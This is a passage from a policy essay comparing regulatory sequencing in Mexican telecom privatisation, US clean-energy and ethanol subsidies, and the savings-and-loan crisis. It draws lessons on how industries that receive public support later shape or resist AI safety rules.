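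Exclusivity can reasonably be defended on the grounds that a buyer who must lay cable to poor villages may need some years of protected profit to pay for it. Governments often granted licences on condition that the company met targets for coverage and quality. Wallsten's finding that protected companies invested less counts against this defence but doesn't rule it out, since governments may have offered protection in the places where investors were most reluctant to build anyway.

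### Telmex

Mexico sold its telephone company as a monopoly and set up the regulator six years later. In December 1990, a group that the businessman Carlos Slim formed with Southwestern Bell and France Télécom bought control of Telmex for about $1.76 billion. Telmex kept the sole right to carry long-distance calls until August 1996. In return, it had to increase its number of lines by 12% a year until the end of 1994 and keep its prices under a cap set in its concession. The communications ministry was responsible for making sure it complied.

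Mexico's approach looked like good practice at the time. Wallsten's 1999 paper quotes a 1992 World Bank study that listed Mexico, Chile and Argentina as countries with "sound macroeconomic and regulatory frameworks". Mexico had no separate telecom regulator then, though some of its neighbours did. In *Telecommunications Liberalization and Regulatory Governance*, Gutiérrez and Berg count eight regulatory commissions that Latin American and Caribbean countries created between 1985 and 1995. Mexico created its own commission, Cofetel, in August 1996, the month the exclusivity ended, and it answered to the ministry.

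Cofetel therefore had to learn its job just as Telmex's new rivals needed its help. Telmex had earned protected profits for six years and owned the lines into nearly every home with a telephone. In 1997 the competition commission declared Telmex dominant in five markets, which allowed Cofetel to impose special duties on it. Cofetel did so in 2000. Telmex fought these decisions with the *amparo*, a constitutional lawsuit in which a judge can suspend a government decision until the case is over, and the duties never properly took effect. In 2004 a World Trade Organization panel found that Mexico had let Telmex charge American carriers too much to connect their calls.

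The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, estimated in its 2012 review of Mexican telecom policy that the badly working market had cost Mexicans $129 billion between 2005 and 2009, or 1.8% of national income a year. At the time of the review, Telmex still had about 80% of fixed lines, and its sister company Telcel had about 70% of mobile customers. The estimate depends on a guess about what Mexicans would have paid, and how many would have had a phone or internet connection, in a market that worked better. Half that amount would still be many times what the group paid for control of Telmex.

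In 2013 the main parties in Mexico's Congress agreed to amend the constitution. The amendment created a new regulator independent of any ministry, the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT), and stopped judges from suspending its decisions during lawsuits. In 2014 the IFT put special duties on América Móvil, the parent of Telmex and Telcel, and a new law barred the company from charging rivals to connect calls to its customers. América Móvil kept suing, and in 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that the IFT, not Congress, had the power to set that charge. But for three years the company had to comply while it sued, which Telmex had largely avoided before 2013.

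In December 2024 Congress amended the constitution again and abolished the IFT, along with the competition commission and several other autonomous bodies. A July 2025 law gave the IFT's work to a new commission inside the federal government's digital agency, which took over that October. The government said it wanted to save money and end duplication. The abolition was part of a general campaign against autonomous agencies, so it fits poorly with the idea that a subsidised company wears its regulator down. Mexico's regulator was weak at first because it was set up late and lost in court, and it later lost its independence because a government with a large majority did not want independent regulators.

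Two of the four questions that apply to every case have clear answers for Telmex. The privilege came before the rules, and the company worked against them. It is less certain that the sale created this opposition, because Telmex had been a powerful state monopoly for years, but the sale did give it private owners with a great deal to lose and a concession to defend. It is also uncertain how much the order contributed to the weak rules. A regulator set up in 1989 would have faced the same judges and the same *amparo*, but it could have written strong interconnection duties into the concession before the sale. Telmex would then have had a much weaker complaint about those duties, because its buyers had accepted them.

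### Did the order cause the difference?

Countries did not choose the order of their reforms at random. A government with a decent telephone company can take its time and build a regulator first, whereas a government with a terrible one may want to sell it immediately. Service after the sale would then be worse in the countries that sold quickly, even if the order made no difference. Wallsten raises this problem, as do Zhang and colleagues. Fixed effects remove lasting differences between countries, but not the effect of a crisis that both prompts a quick sale and depresses investment for years afterwards.

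Gasmi and Recuero Virto (2009), in *The Determinants and Impact of Telecommunications Reforms in Developing Countries*, tested both how reforms affected phone lines and how a country's circumstances affected its reforms. They too used data on 86 developing countries from 1985 to 1999. Countries with riskier institutions and tighter budgets were more likely to choose reforms that brought in money, namely selling the company and allowing competition in digital mobile service, and less likely to create a separate regulator. The reforms that brought in money were associated with more fixed lines, while the effect of a separate regulator on fixed lines was negative or not significant.

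If better-governed states are the ones that create regulators, some of the benefit attributed to the regulator in simpler comparisons may come from the state itself. Estache and colleagues, using data on 204 countries, also found that a separate regulator had no significant effect on the number of subscribers, though it was associated with cheaper local calls. Neither paper tests whether the regulator came before or after the sale, so neither refutes Wallsten's result on order, but together they make it harder to be confident about why the order would matter.

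The measure of regulation is also crude. Nearly all of these studies record only whether a country has a separate regulator, so an agency with five staff and no power to fine counts the same as a strong one. Wallsten suggests reading the variable as a sign that a country is inclined to reform its regulation, rather than as the effect of the agency itself. On that reading, countries that planned the rules before the sale did better, and the plan may have mattered more than the date the regulator started work.

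### Where the lobbying would be

Most of these studies measure the reforms, their order and the results (lines, prices and investment), but not what happened in between, when any lobbying would have taken place. Zhang and colleagues expect private owners to lobby against quick competition, and Cambini and colleagues suspect capture, but neither group counts lobbyists, court cases or campaign money. A regulator created late could do badly because the company had grown strong, or because the regulator needed years to hire engineers and set up an accounting system.

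*Regulatory Reforms in the Telecommunications Sector in Developing Countries* looks directly at interest groups in 50 countries from 1990 to 1998. Reform was more likely where groups that stood to gain were strong, measured by the size of the financial sector and the share of people living in cities. It was less likely where the existing telephone company had already made large investments. Gasmi and Recuero Virto, who cite the study, attribute this to such companies' strong incentive to oppose reform. Coate and Morris similarly argue that a firm fights hardest for a policy after building something that depends on it.

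However, many of these companies belonged to the state, and a state telephone company, with its staff and unions, can resist reform just as a private owner can. Delaying the sale therefore does not keep a country free of a lobby, and a government that waits until it has a perfect regulator may find that the state company blocks both the regulator and the sale. This supports the wide claim, that size and sunk investment create the opposition, at least as well as the narrow claim, that public favours do.

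The economist Roger Noll argued in *Telecommunications Reform in Developing Countries* that reformers in the same period paid too little attention to building regulators that the reformed monopoly could not capture, and that some governments cared more about the sale price than about long-term benefits to consumers. An AI ministry that measures its success by the investment it announces could make the same mistake.

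The strongest telephone evidence is also the hardest to apply to AI. A telecom regulator that forces a monopoly to connect its rivals' calls helps the industry grow, so more rules can go together with more telephones. This is partly why investors paid more for telephone companies that had a regulator. A rule that makes an AI company test a model for six months before release may make the industry safer without helping it grow. Clear rules may still be worth something to that company's investors, but the telephone data don't show that they would pay more for a company under a rule that slows it down.

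## Environmental policy: clean-energy subsidies and corn ethanol

Environmental rules are a closer parallel to AI safety duties than telephone regulation is, because they usually cost somebody money, while telephone regulators mostly helped their industry grow. Clean energy and corn ethanol are useful to compare because the United States began to support both with the Energy Tax Act of 1978 and later tried to limit greenhouse gas emissions in ways that affected both. Clean-energy companies stood to gain from such limits, while most ethanol plants got an exemption from them.

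### Why carbon prices are hard to pass

The climate rule most economists recommend is a *carbon price*, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide that a company emits. A government can set the charge as a tax, or it can cap total emissions, issue permits up to the cap and let companies trade them, so that the market sets the price.

At a carbon price of €50 a tonne, a gas power station that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour pays €20 more to produce each megawatt-hour, and a coal station that emits 0.9 tonnes pays €45 more. A wind farm pays nothing extra. If the gas station's costs set the market price, as they often do, the wind farm also sells each megawatt-hour for €20 more.

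Only about 40 countries had such a price at the end of 2020, according to *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). About 85% of global emissions therefore had no explicit price.

Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues describe four kinds of obstacle to climate policy in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017). Cutting emissions gets more expensive as targets get stricter. The cost falls heavily on a few well-organised industries, while the benefits spread over the whole world and future generations, much as in Olson's account of lobbying. A government may also lack the officials to run a scheme or the legal power to adopt it. EU tax measures need the consent of every member state, a decisive reason the EU chose emissions trading over a carbon tax. Finally, a country that acts alone pays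 the full cost of a benefit that everybody shares, and may lose factories to countries without a carbon price.

The United States came closest to a national carbon price in 2009, when the House passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act but the Senate did not. Driscoll (2025), in *Laying Green Groundwork*, attributes the failure to the country's reliance on household consumption for economic growth. Household consumption accounted for about 55% of US growth between 2009 and 2019, compared with 3% in Germany, and fossil fuels power most of that consumption. Senators from both parties feared that higher energy prices would hurt their voters.

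### The case for subsidies first

Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues (2015), in *Winning coalitions for climate policy*, proposed supporting clean industry first, so that it would back a carbon price later. Subsidies can make wind turbines and solar panels cheaper, as manufacturers learn from making more of them, so a later carbon price hurts households less. They can also create companies and investors that would profit from a carbon price, the sort of constituency that Dewatripont and Roland wanted early reforms to build.

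Pahle and colleagues set a demanding standard for proving that this has happened. A researcher has to show that an obstacle existed, that the earlier policy helped to remove it and how, and that a stricter policy followed as a result, rather than just coming later. They also warn that subsidies are hard to withdraw, so a country can be left with an expensive policy that crowds out the carbon price. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, add that recipients may receive more public money than they need.

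A 1991 German law supported renewable electricity, and the Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 went much further by guaranteeing producers a fixed price for years and a connection to the grid, with no limit on the number of projects. Solar power then needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour. Large utilities were reluctant to change their business, so the law directed its benefits to new manufacturers and investors. In 2002 the environment minister won control of renewable energy from the economics ministry, which had mostly promoted the established energy companies.

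The EU's emissions trading scheme began in 2005 and gave industrial and power companies free permits. Power companies later had to buy theirs at auction. In 2011 Germany adopted a plan to get at least 80% of its electricity from renewables by 2050. The cost of solar power had fallen greatly by then, but the total amount of support was becoming a problem. The surcharge that electricity customers paid to fund it rose from €35.9 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.7 in 2013. The government replaced fixed prices for renewable power with a premium in 2014 and then with auctions. By 2016 it had exempted more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of Germany's electricity, from at least part of the surcharge. In 2021 it added a national carbon price on heating and transport fuels.

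California began with rules rather than subsidies. It regulated air quality from the 1960s and promoted energy conservation and renewables from the 1970s, so its utilities got used to environmental policy and its Air Resources Board built up an expert staff. In 2002 the state required utilities to buy a share of their power from renewable sources and passed a law on greenhouse gases from new cars. In 2006 it adopted a statewide emissions limit, which it later enforced partly through emissions trading.

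Opponents tried to suspend the 2006 law through a ballot initiative in 2010. Renewable energy companies and other green businesses were prominent in defending the law, and voters rejected the initiative. The legislature has since tightened the targets and extended the trading scheme to 2045.

California's 2010 vote is the best evidence from either California or Germany that a promoted industry will defend a rule. The German evidence is weaker because the coalition that Pahle and colleagues describe continued to strongly support the renewables law, which subsidized its members. Falling costs and new officials probably did more to prepare Germany for stricter targets than solar companies' support for a carbon price, and much of the German solar industry had collapsed by the mid-2010s. California had already regulated air quality for decades, so its experience supports starting early with modest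 rules at least as well as it supports starting with subsidies.

### What the IMF economists found

Linsenmeier and colleagues tested the idea on the G20 countries and other large emitters. They sorted climate policies into eight types, including regulations, subsidies, research funding, voluntary agreements and carbon prices, and recorded when each country first used each type in each of six sectors. A country can score from 0 to 48. The score measures how widely a government has acted, not how much it spent, so a labelling scheme for refrigerators and a $100 billion subsidy programme each count as one.

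In 12 of the 15 countries that had adopted a carbon price by the end of 2020, carbon pricing came after all seven other types of policy. The wait averaged about 5 years in the EU countries and 18 in Canada. Countries that adopted a price in a given year had used about 11 more combinations of policy and sector than countries that hadn't adopted one, a statistically significant difference. Adopters with broader policies also tended to start with a higher carbon price, but this result is less robust to leaving out individual countries.

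These results support the claim that carbon pricing comes late, but not the claim that subsidies have to come first, because regulations appeared before grants and subsidies in ten of the 15 countries. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom got their carbon price through a single EU decision, so the sample has fewer than 15 independent cases. There was also too little data to include Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Poland. They were among the first countries to price carbon, so they are the most likely to have done it in a different order.

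It is also uncertain which causes which. A government that already plans a carbon price has reason to subsidise alternatives first, in which case the plan explains the subsidies. The gap also shrinks when the economists control for national characteristics, so some countries probably adopt more of every kind of climate policy. Linsenmeier and colleagues say the link isn't necessarily causal. Later adopters also needed fewer earlier policies, perhaps because clean technology had become cheaper everywhere and governments had learned from one another.

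### How long the carbon price can wait

If subsidies come first, a government needs to know how long it can delay the carbon price. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this with a computer model of the American energy system in *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, which *Nature Climate Change* published online in December 2025. The model covers all 50 states up to 2050, according to Clark in *How Climate Policies that Incentivize and Penalize Can Drive the Clean Energy Transition*. The researchers simulated subsidies alone, a carbon price alone, subsidies followed by a price after 10 or 20 years, and subsidies that stop and restart as governments change.

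Peng's *What About Emissions?* finds that steady subsidies cut energy emissions by 32% between 2015 and 2030, while stop-start subsidies cut them by 24%. But subsidies alone did not achieve deep cuts by mid-century in the main scenarios. They make clean energy cheaper without making fossil fuels more expensive, so Americans keep using a lot of oil and gas. To reach the same total emissions, a government that starts with subsidies eventually needs a higher carbon price than one that starts with a carbon price.

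| Policy | Carbon price needed in 2050, compared with pricing from the start |
| --- | --- |
| Ten years of subsidies, then a carbon price | 11% higher |
| Twenty years of subsidies, then a carbon price | Up to 40% higher |
| Stop-start subsidies, then a late carbon price | 67% higher |

Delaying the carbon price by ten years therefore costs fairly little, at least if the government keeps its subsidies steady and then does impose the price. The model leaves out lobbying, so it can't show whether ten years of subsidies would make a carbon price easier to pass. But oil and gas companies stay large under subsidies in the model, which suggests that subsidies may create new supporters of a carbon price without weakening its existing opponents.

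### The Inflation Reduction Act

The United States tried the first half of this sequence on a very large scale. After years of failed bills that would have penalised emitters, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) in August 2022. *Same old story with a different ending*, a study of American climate policy networks, describes the act as rewarding clean energy without explicitly harming fossil fuel companies. Estimates of its clean-energy incentives ran up to $730 billion over ten years.

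Republicans voted unanimously against the Inflation Reduction Act, but their districts stood to receive 85% of the investment and 68% of the jobs, according to *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. This was partly deliberate, as the law's supporters expected businesses and workers in those districts to press their representatives to keep it. In January 2025, with Republicans in control of the White House and Congress, Mihan and Fankhauser named 32 House Republicans who might resist a full repeal (*Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?*).

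The lobby appeared more or less as expected. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking for any changes to be targeted and pragmatic. The American Clean Power Association spent $3.8 million on lobbying between April and June, more than six times as much as a year earlier (Environmental Health News, *Renewable energy lobbyists spend millions to fight GOP rollback of climate incentives*). The Solar Energy Industries Association spent $950,000, its highest quarterly total since at least 1999 (Axios, 2025).

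The House nevertheless passed its version of the cuts in May by 215 votes to 214, Grist reported, so a single Republican could have stopped it by switching sides. On 3 July all 21 signatories of the letter voted for the final bill, according to The New Republic's *The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters' Wishes on Clean Energy*. The Spokesman-Review found that the Republicans from 17 of the 20 districts due to gain most from the IRA's tax credit for manufacturers also voted for it.

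Congress did not cut all of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy tax credits. *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), a two-part analysis by the Congressional Research Service, reviews each credit. The table lists the main changes.

| Supported activity | After the July 2025 law |
| --- | --- |
| New wind and solar farms | Credit only if building began before 5 July 2026 or the farm produces electricity before 2028 |
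| Other new zero-emission power, such as nuclear | Full credit if building begins before 2033, with limits on foreign links |
| Existing nuclear plants | Credit kept, with limits on foreign links |
| Carbon capture | Credit kept, and raised by about 40% for carbon that companies reuse |
| Making clean-energy parts | Credit kept with new limits, which cut its projected cost by about half |
| Hydrogen | Building must begin before 2028 instead of 2033 |
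| Buying an electric car | Credit ended for cars acquired after September 2025 |
| Home solar panels | Credit ended after December 2025 |
| Low-carbon fuels, including ethanol | Credit extended from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029 |

The first House version would have essentially repealed the credits for all new clean electricity, according to *Setbacks and Silver Linings* (2025), an analysis by the climate policy group C2ES. Senators also removed a proposed tax on new wind and solar farms after several moderates objected, Taxpayers for Common Sense reported. The clean-energy lobby's spending therefore achieved something, mostly by limiting the industry's losses.

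One year later, the industry was smaller than it might have been, but not ruined. Axios' *Clean energy hurt but resilient one year after GOP budget law* (2026) cites a May 2026 forecast of wind installations up to 2035 that was 13% higher than the forecast made just after the law passed. It also warns that nobody can separate the law's effect from other factors, such as weaker growth in demand for electric cars. The Roosevelt Institute's *Where America's Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Emissions Trajectories Stand* (2026) concludes that the cuts and the administration's support for fossil fuels together put earlier emissions goals further out of reach.

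### Why the new industry lost

One explanation is that voters never gave the IRA credit for the projects it supported. In *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) surveyed 5,026 Americans in 2024 and compared people who lived near new projects with others in the same state. Those living nearest were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to have noticed a project, but no more likely to think President Biden was responsible. Nationally, 49% of respondents gave their governor some credit for clean-energy investment, and 41% gave Biden some. Governors also commented on more new factories than the White House did, and companies most often thanked governors and local officials.

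The 2024 election results fit this finding. The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, by political scientists Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd, found no increase in the Democratic presidential vote in counties that received new clean-energy factories. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) covers elections for president, Congress and governor, and reports no consistent reward or punishment from voters.

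Bergquist and Shepherd also interviewed people around two large battery factories, in Michigan and Kentucky. The Kentucky factory was due to create one job for every 22 people in the county, yet most local leaders there thought state money had mattered more than federal money. They also assumed the factory was safe whatever Congress did to the subsidies. Many future workers had not yet been hired or moved to the area, but residents who disliked the Michigan factory already lived next to it and could vote. In August 2024 they voted out three township board members who had supported it. In December 2025 Ford announced that both factories would turn away from electric vehicles and that many of the Kentucky workers would lose their jobs.

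Support for the policy can grow without an increase in gratitude to the president. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026) compares places that qualified for an extra IRA bonus because of their links to fossil fuels with similar places that did not. The bonus areas got 33% more renewable investment, and support for renewable energy policies rose more there, especially among Republicans. The law's designers had hoped for this feedback, but it did not extend to the members of Congress who cast the deciding votes.

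Party loyalty probably explains most of the votes in Congress. The bill carried almost all of President Trump's domestic programme, including tax cuts, and a Republican who wanted to save a solar factory would have had to defeat the whole bill. The CSIS analysis compares this with a 2023 vote on tariffs for imported solar panels, when less was at stake. For each solar factory in the district, a Democrat was more than twice as likely to break with the party and support the tariffs. That vote split the solar industry, since manufacturers wanted tariffs and installers did not, and it was not a contest between clean energy and oil. The estimate is fragile because only 12 Democrats defected, but it suggests that a local industry can influence a member's vote when the party does not care very much.

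The subsidies that survived the 2025 law served established lobbies that the governing party already listened to, as well as newer ones. The American Petroleum Institute, the main oil lobby, worked on the credits for carbon capture, hydrogen and clean fuels. Don Bacon of Nebraska, the only signatory who answered The New Republic's questions, pointed to what the bill did for nuclear power and biofuels.

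Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex* treats the repeal as the end of the theory that green subsidies build their own political support. The political scientist Kupzok (2025), in *New Foreign Affairs article on IRA rollback, climate policy coalitions*, still sees such subsidies as the most promising way to build a coalition for cutting emissions. The IRA may have had too little time to build support, since it had less than three years, while Germany had 11 years between its renewables law of 2000 and its 2011 plan. But lack of time explains little about the wind and solar lobbies, which had defended federal tax credits for decades before the IRA made them larger.

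The IRA is evidence against the narrow claim that subsidies create a lobby that governments can't resist. Public money did strengthen the lobby, since its spending and the letter from Congress both came after the subsidies, but the lobby then failed to protect even its own subsidies. The IRA is weaker evidence on whether subsidies make a later rule easier to pass, because Congress never got as far as a carbon price.

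### Corn ethanol

Ethanol is an alcohol that American distillers make mostly from corn, and fuel companies blend it into petrol. The 1978 law exempted petrol with 10% ethanol from the federal fuel tax of 4 cents a gallon, which was worth 40 cents for each gallon of ethanol. Congress renewed the support in various forms for more than 30 years. In 2005 it also required fuel companies to use 7.5 billion gallons of renewable fuel a year by 2012, and in 2007 it raised the target to 36 billion gallons by 2022, of which up to 15 billion could come from corn.

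The 2007 law also included a kind of safety rule, which required ethanol to cause at least 20% less greenhouse gas emissions than petrol, from growing the corn to burning the fuel. But Congress exempted the output of plants that already existed or were under construction when the law was signed in December 2007. Those plants could supply most of the corn ethanol the mandate allowed, so the rule applied mainly to new plants, which the industry had little reason to build.

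The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was under pressure too. In May 2009 it proposed to count emissions over 100 years as well as over 30, according to *Climate Change Abatement Strategies*. The longer period would have made ethanol look better, because ploughing new land releases a lot of carbon at once and ethanol would have had more years to make up for it. Frank O'Donnell of the campaign group Clean Air Watch complained of a possible "exception to good science" for "a favored special interest". In its final rule of 2010 the EPA used 30 years, and still found that emissions from ethanol made in a modern gas-heated plant would be 21.4% lower than those from petrol, just above the minimum reduction required.

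Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, reached a very different figure. They estimated what corn, soybean and wheat prices would have been without the larger mandate, and how much land farmers would have planted. They concluded that the mandate raised corn prices by about 30% and led farmers to cultivate 2.1 million more hectares of cropland. Turning grassland into cropland releases carbon from the soil, and extra fertiliser releases nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. The table compares the results in grams of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, for each megajoule of energy in the fuel.

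| | EPA's estimate | EPA's estimate with Lark and colleagues' figure for US land |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emissions from changes in US land use | −3.8 | 38.7 |
| All emissions from ethanol | 73.2 | 115.7 |
| Compared with petrol | 21.4% less | 24.3% more |

The two columns differ only on land, so that is what the argument is about. Falconi and colleagues (2022), in *Inconsistencies in domestic land use change study*, objected that the corn prices Lark's team projected for a world without the mandate were below farmers' production costs in 8 of 11 years. They also said that three crops can't represent the whole farm economy, and that the usual models of world agriculture give lower figures. In *Reply to Falconi et al.* (2022), Lark and colleagues defended their price analysis and argued that evidence from observed changes in farming should improve on those models, not be overridden by them.

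Whether ethanol is better than petrol depends on this dispute. If emissions from American land were half of Lark's estimate, ethanol's total emissions would still be about 3% higher than petrol's by the EPA's accounting. But a model from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, gives much lower land emissions both in the United States and abroad. With Argonne's land figures in the EPA's total, ethanol's emissions would be about 42% lower than petrol's. Nobody has settled which estimate is right, so we don't know how much harm the exemption did. It clearly mattered for old plants that burned coal for heat, since they would have struggled to meet the 20% minimum under any of these estimates.

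It is also uncertain how far lobbying explains the exemption. Legislators often exempt existing plants from new environmental rules because the owners invested under the old rules and some plants would otherwise close. The industry got its support 29 years before the rule, which exempted nearly all of the industry.

### What ethanol lost and kept

Ethanol producers have also lost a large fight. By 2011 the tax credit was costing the government nearly $6 billion a year, and its opponents included budget hawks, environmentalists, and livestock farmers who were paying more for corn. In June the Senate voted 73 to 27 to end it early. Congress then let it lapse at the end of the year, along with a tariff on imported ethanol.

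This was a real defeat, and it supports Engstrom's observation that concentrated interests often lose. But by then the mandate required fuel companies to buy ethanol whether or not the government paid them to, so the credit was worth much less to distillers. Production dipped in 2012, a drought year, and soon recovered. The mandate and the exemption both survived. Coate and Morris would probably have expected this, since a distillery is almost useless without a market for ethanol, and its owners had more reason to fight for the market than for the credit.

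Congress favored ethanol again in 2025. The law that cut support for wind and solar farms also extended the clean fuel credit by two years and barred officials from counting indirect land-use change in a fuel's emissions, according to CRS. Such land-use change happens when farmers plough new land to grow food that biofuel crops have displaced. Leaving it out makes corn ethanol look cleaner and qualifies its producers for more money. Congress's tax estimators expect the change to the credit, with a smaller one for biodiesel, to add $25.7 billion to deficits by 2034.

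There is a reasonable case for ignoring indirect effects. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2017) calculated in *The social inefficiency of regulating indirect land use change due to biofuels* that counting these effects in a national fuel standard would have increased emissions savings by only 1.3% to 2.6% between 2007 and 2027, and they judged doing so inefficient. A tax credit differs from a fuel standard, though, because underestimating a fuel's emissions costs taxpayers money directly.

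### Who gains from the rule and who pays

The two industries wanted different things because the rules raised costs for different companies. A carbon price raises costs for a wind farm's competitors. In the example, a price of €50 a tonne earned the wind farm an extra €20 per megawatt-hour without any change on its part. The 20% rule would have forced existing distilleries to buy new boilers or shut down if it had applied to them. Because they were exempt, it instead raised costs for anyone who wanted to build a competing plant, so the existing owners could happily accept it, as Philip Morris apparently accepted tobacco regulation.

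A company's position can also change if someone else pays. *The Decarbonization Bargain* describes how some carbon-heavy industries that can clean up their production have joined green groups in demanding public money to do it. Germany's free permits and surcharge exemptions were similarly meant to stop heavy industry from blocking the policy. Power companies later lost their free permits, so a government can withdraw such an exemption. Ethanol's exemption has no end date and is still in place.

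Most AI safety duties resemble the ethanol rule. A duty to test a large model falls on the company that builds it, which also receives the computing power and the grants. An AI developer might still favour the duty if it could comply more cheaply than its rivals or get an exemption for its existing products, but it lacks a wind farm's reason to support regulation, which is that the rules fall on other companies.

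Even a company that gains from a rule may not lobby for it. The American tax credit for wind power has paid up to $25 per megawatt-hour. A wind farm that competes with gas would need a carbon price of about $62 a tonne to gain as much. Axios's account of the American Clean Power Association's lobbying in 2025 lists the tax credits, offshore leases, projects on federal land and a bill to share offshore revenue with coastal communities, but not a carbon price.

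## Financial deregulation: new freedoms before supervision

Clean-energy companies and ethanol distillers received money or guaranteed buyers, while banks and similar lenders receive a government promise to repay their depositors if they fail. When public insurance covers a lender's deposits, permission to make riskier loans works much like a subsidy, because the owners keep the profits and the insurer bears most of the losses. Deregulation alone is not promotion, since lifting a rule gives nobody money. The corresponding safety rules require lenders to risk enough of their own money, and examiners check that they do. American savings and loan associations got their new freedoms in 1980 and 1982, and strict supervision followed in 1989.

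### The savings and loans

Savings and loan associations (S&Ls) took deposits from households and lent the money to home buyers, usually in fixed-rate loans lasting decades. Laws of the 1930s gave them cheap credit, deposit insurance and their own regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board. Ordinary banks had a separate insurer, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). According to the FDIC's history, *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, the Bank Board had always promoted the industry's growth and also ran its insurance fund. Its supervisors worked for regional banks that the S&Ls owned.

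When interest rates soared around 1980, S&Ls had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. They lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. By the end of 1982, 415 were insolvent, owing more than they owned. Closing them would have cost about $25 billion, but the insurance fund had only $6.3 billion. The Reagan administration firmly opposed spending public money on the problem, so the government kept the insolvent S&Ls open and gave the whole industry new ways to earn money.

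| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 1980 law | Raised insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account, let federal S&Ls finance property development, and began to phase out limits on deposit interest |
| November 1980 to January 1982 | Bank Board cut the capital that S&Ls needed from 5% to 3% of insured deposits |
| April 1982 | Bank Board let a single person own an S&L, which had previously needed at least 400 shareholders |
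| 1982 law | Let S&Ls lend developers the full appraised value of a project |

New S&Ls had even lower capital requirements. An owner could start one with $2 million and have $1.3 billion in assets by the end of the first year. That is about 15 cents of the owner's money for every $100 of assets.

### Why an insolvent lender gambles

Suppose an S&L owes its insured depositors $100 million and its loans are worth $95 million. It can keep its safe loans, or it can lend to a property developer whose project has an even chance of succeeding. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, leaving out interest.

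| | Keeps safe loans | Gambles and wins | Gambles and loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of loans | 95 | 115 | 65 |
| Owners receive | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Insurer pays | 5 | 0 | 35 |

The gamble lowers the average value of the loans from $95 million to $90 million. But the owners gain $7.5 million on average, while the insurer's expected loss rises from $5 million to $17.5 million. Depositors have no reason to object, because the insurer repays them either way. If the loans were worth $130 million, the owners would turn the gamble down. They would have $30 million of their own at stake, and the gamble would leave them with either $50 million or nothing, an average of $25 million.

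Deposit insurance also lets the S&L gamble on a larger scale. It can attract deposits from across the country by offering slightly more interest than its competitors, because each saver is insured for up to $100,000. Empire Savings and Loan, near Dallas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983, and failed in March 1984. The S&L industry grew by 56% from the end of 1982 to the end of 1985, more than twice as fast as banks.

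### The fight over supervision

The Bank Board already had the legal powers it needed, but too few people to use them. Congress had given financial regulators wide authority to penalise lenders in 1978, two years before the first deregulation law, according to the FDIC's *Banking Legislation and Regulation*. In 1984 the Bank Board's examiners earned $24,775 a year on average, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC, and S&Ls regularly hired away the experienced ones. The Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers for more than 3,000 institutions. In Texas and neighbouring states, examinations fell by a third after the Board moved its regional office in 1983, while Texan S&Ls were growing twice as fast as the national average.

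In late 1984 the Bank Board, under its chairman Edwin Gray, began to limit the growth of S&Ls and their direct investments in property and other businesses. Growth fell from nearly 20% in 1984 to less than 10% in 1985. The industry, the administration and key members of Congress bitterly opposed the crackdown, and some of them called the regulators "Gestapo-like".

In the best-known case, five senators met in April 1987 with regulators who were investigating Lincoln Savings in California. Its owner, Charles Keating, had raised about $1.3 million for the senators' campaigns and causes. The Bank Board later took the case away from its San Francisco office, which had recommended seizing Lincoln. Lincoln stayed open until April 1989 and cost the government around $3 billion. The case fits Engstrom's worry about individual enforcement decisions.

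In 1986 and 1987 the industry also fought the administration's attempts to refill the insurance fund. Healthy S&Ls had to pay for the refill, and insolvent ones had reason to fear a fund that could afford to close them. The 1987 law let the fund borrow up to $10.8 billion, but no more than $3.75 billion in any 12 months. By the end of 1988 the fund had a deficit of $75 billion, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Closing Troubled Financial Institutions* (1990). *The S&L Debacle*, a lecture published by the Heritage Foundation, describes the early errors as honest mistakes but argues that campaign contributions increasingly influenced those made after 1985.

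President George H. W. Bush proposed a clean-up within three weeks of taking office in 1989. That year's law abolished the Bank Board and its insurance fund, tightened capital requirements and paid to close the insolvent S&Ls. The FDIC's history puts the total cost at just over $160 billion, including $132 billion from taxpayers. Ely's *Savings and Loan Crisis* gives a later figure of $124 billion for taxpayers by the end of 2004, plus about $30 billion that healthy S&Ls and banks had to pay. Both totals are about six times the estimated cost of closing the insolvent S&Ls in early 1983.

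The industry's campaign explains only part of that increase. By 1986 the S&Ls had already made many of the bad loans, and property prices were falling in the Southwest. Insurance and deregulation strengthened the industry's lobby by bringing in new owners with a lot to lose from strict examiners, but they did not create it. The industry's main association had helped write the supervisory law long before the 1980s, and one of its lobbyists later admitted that it "probably gave the business too much protection".

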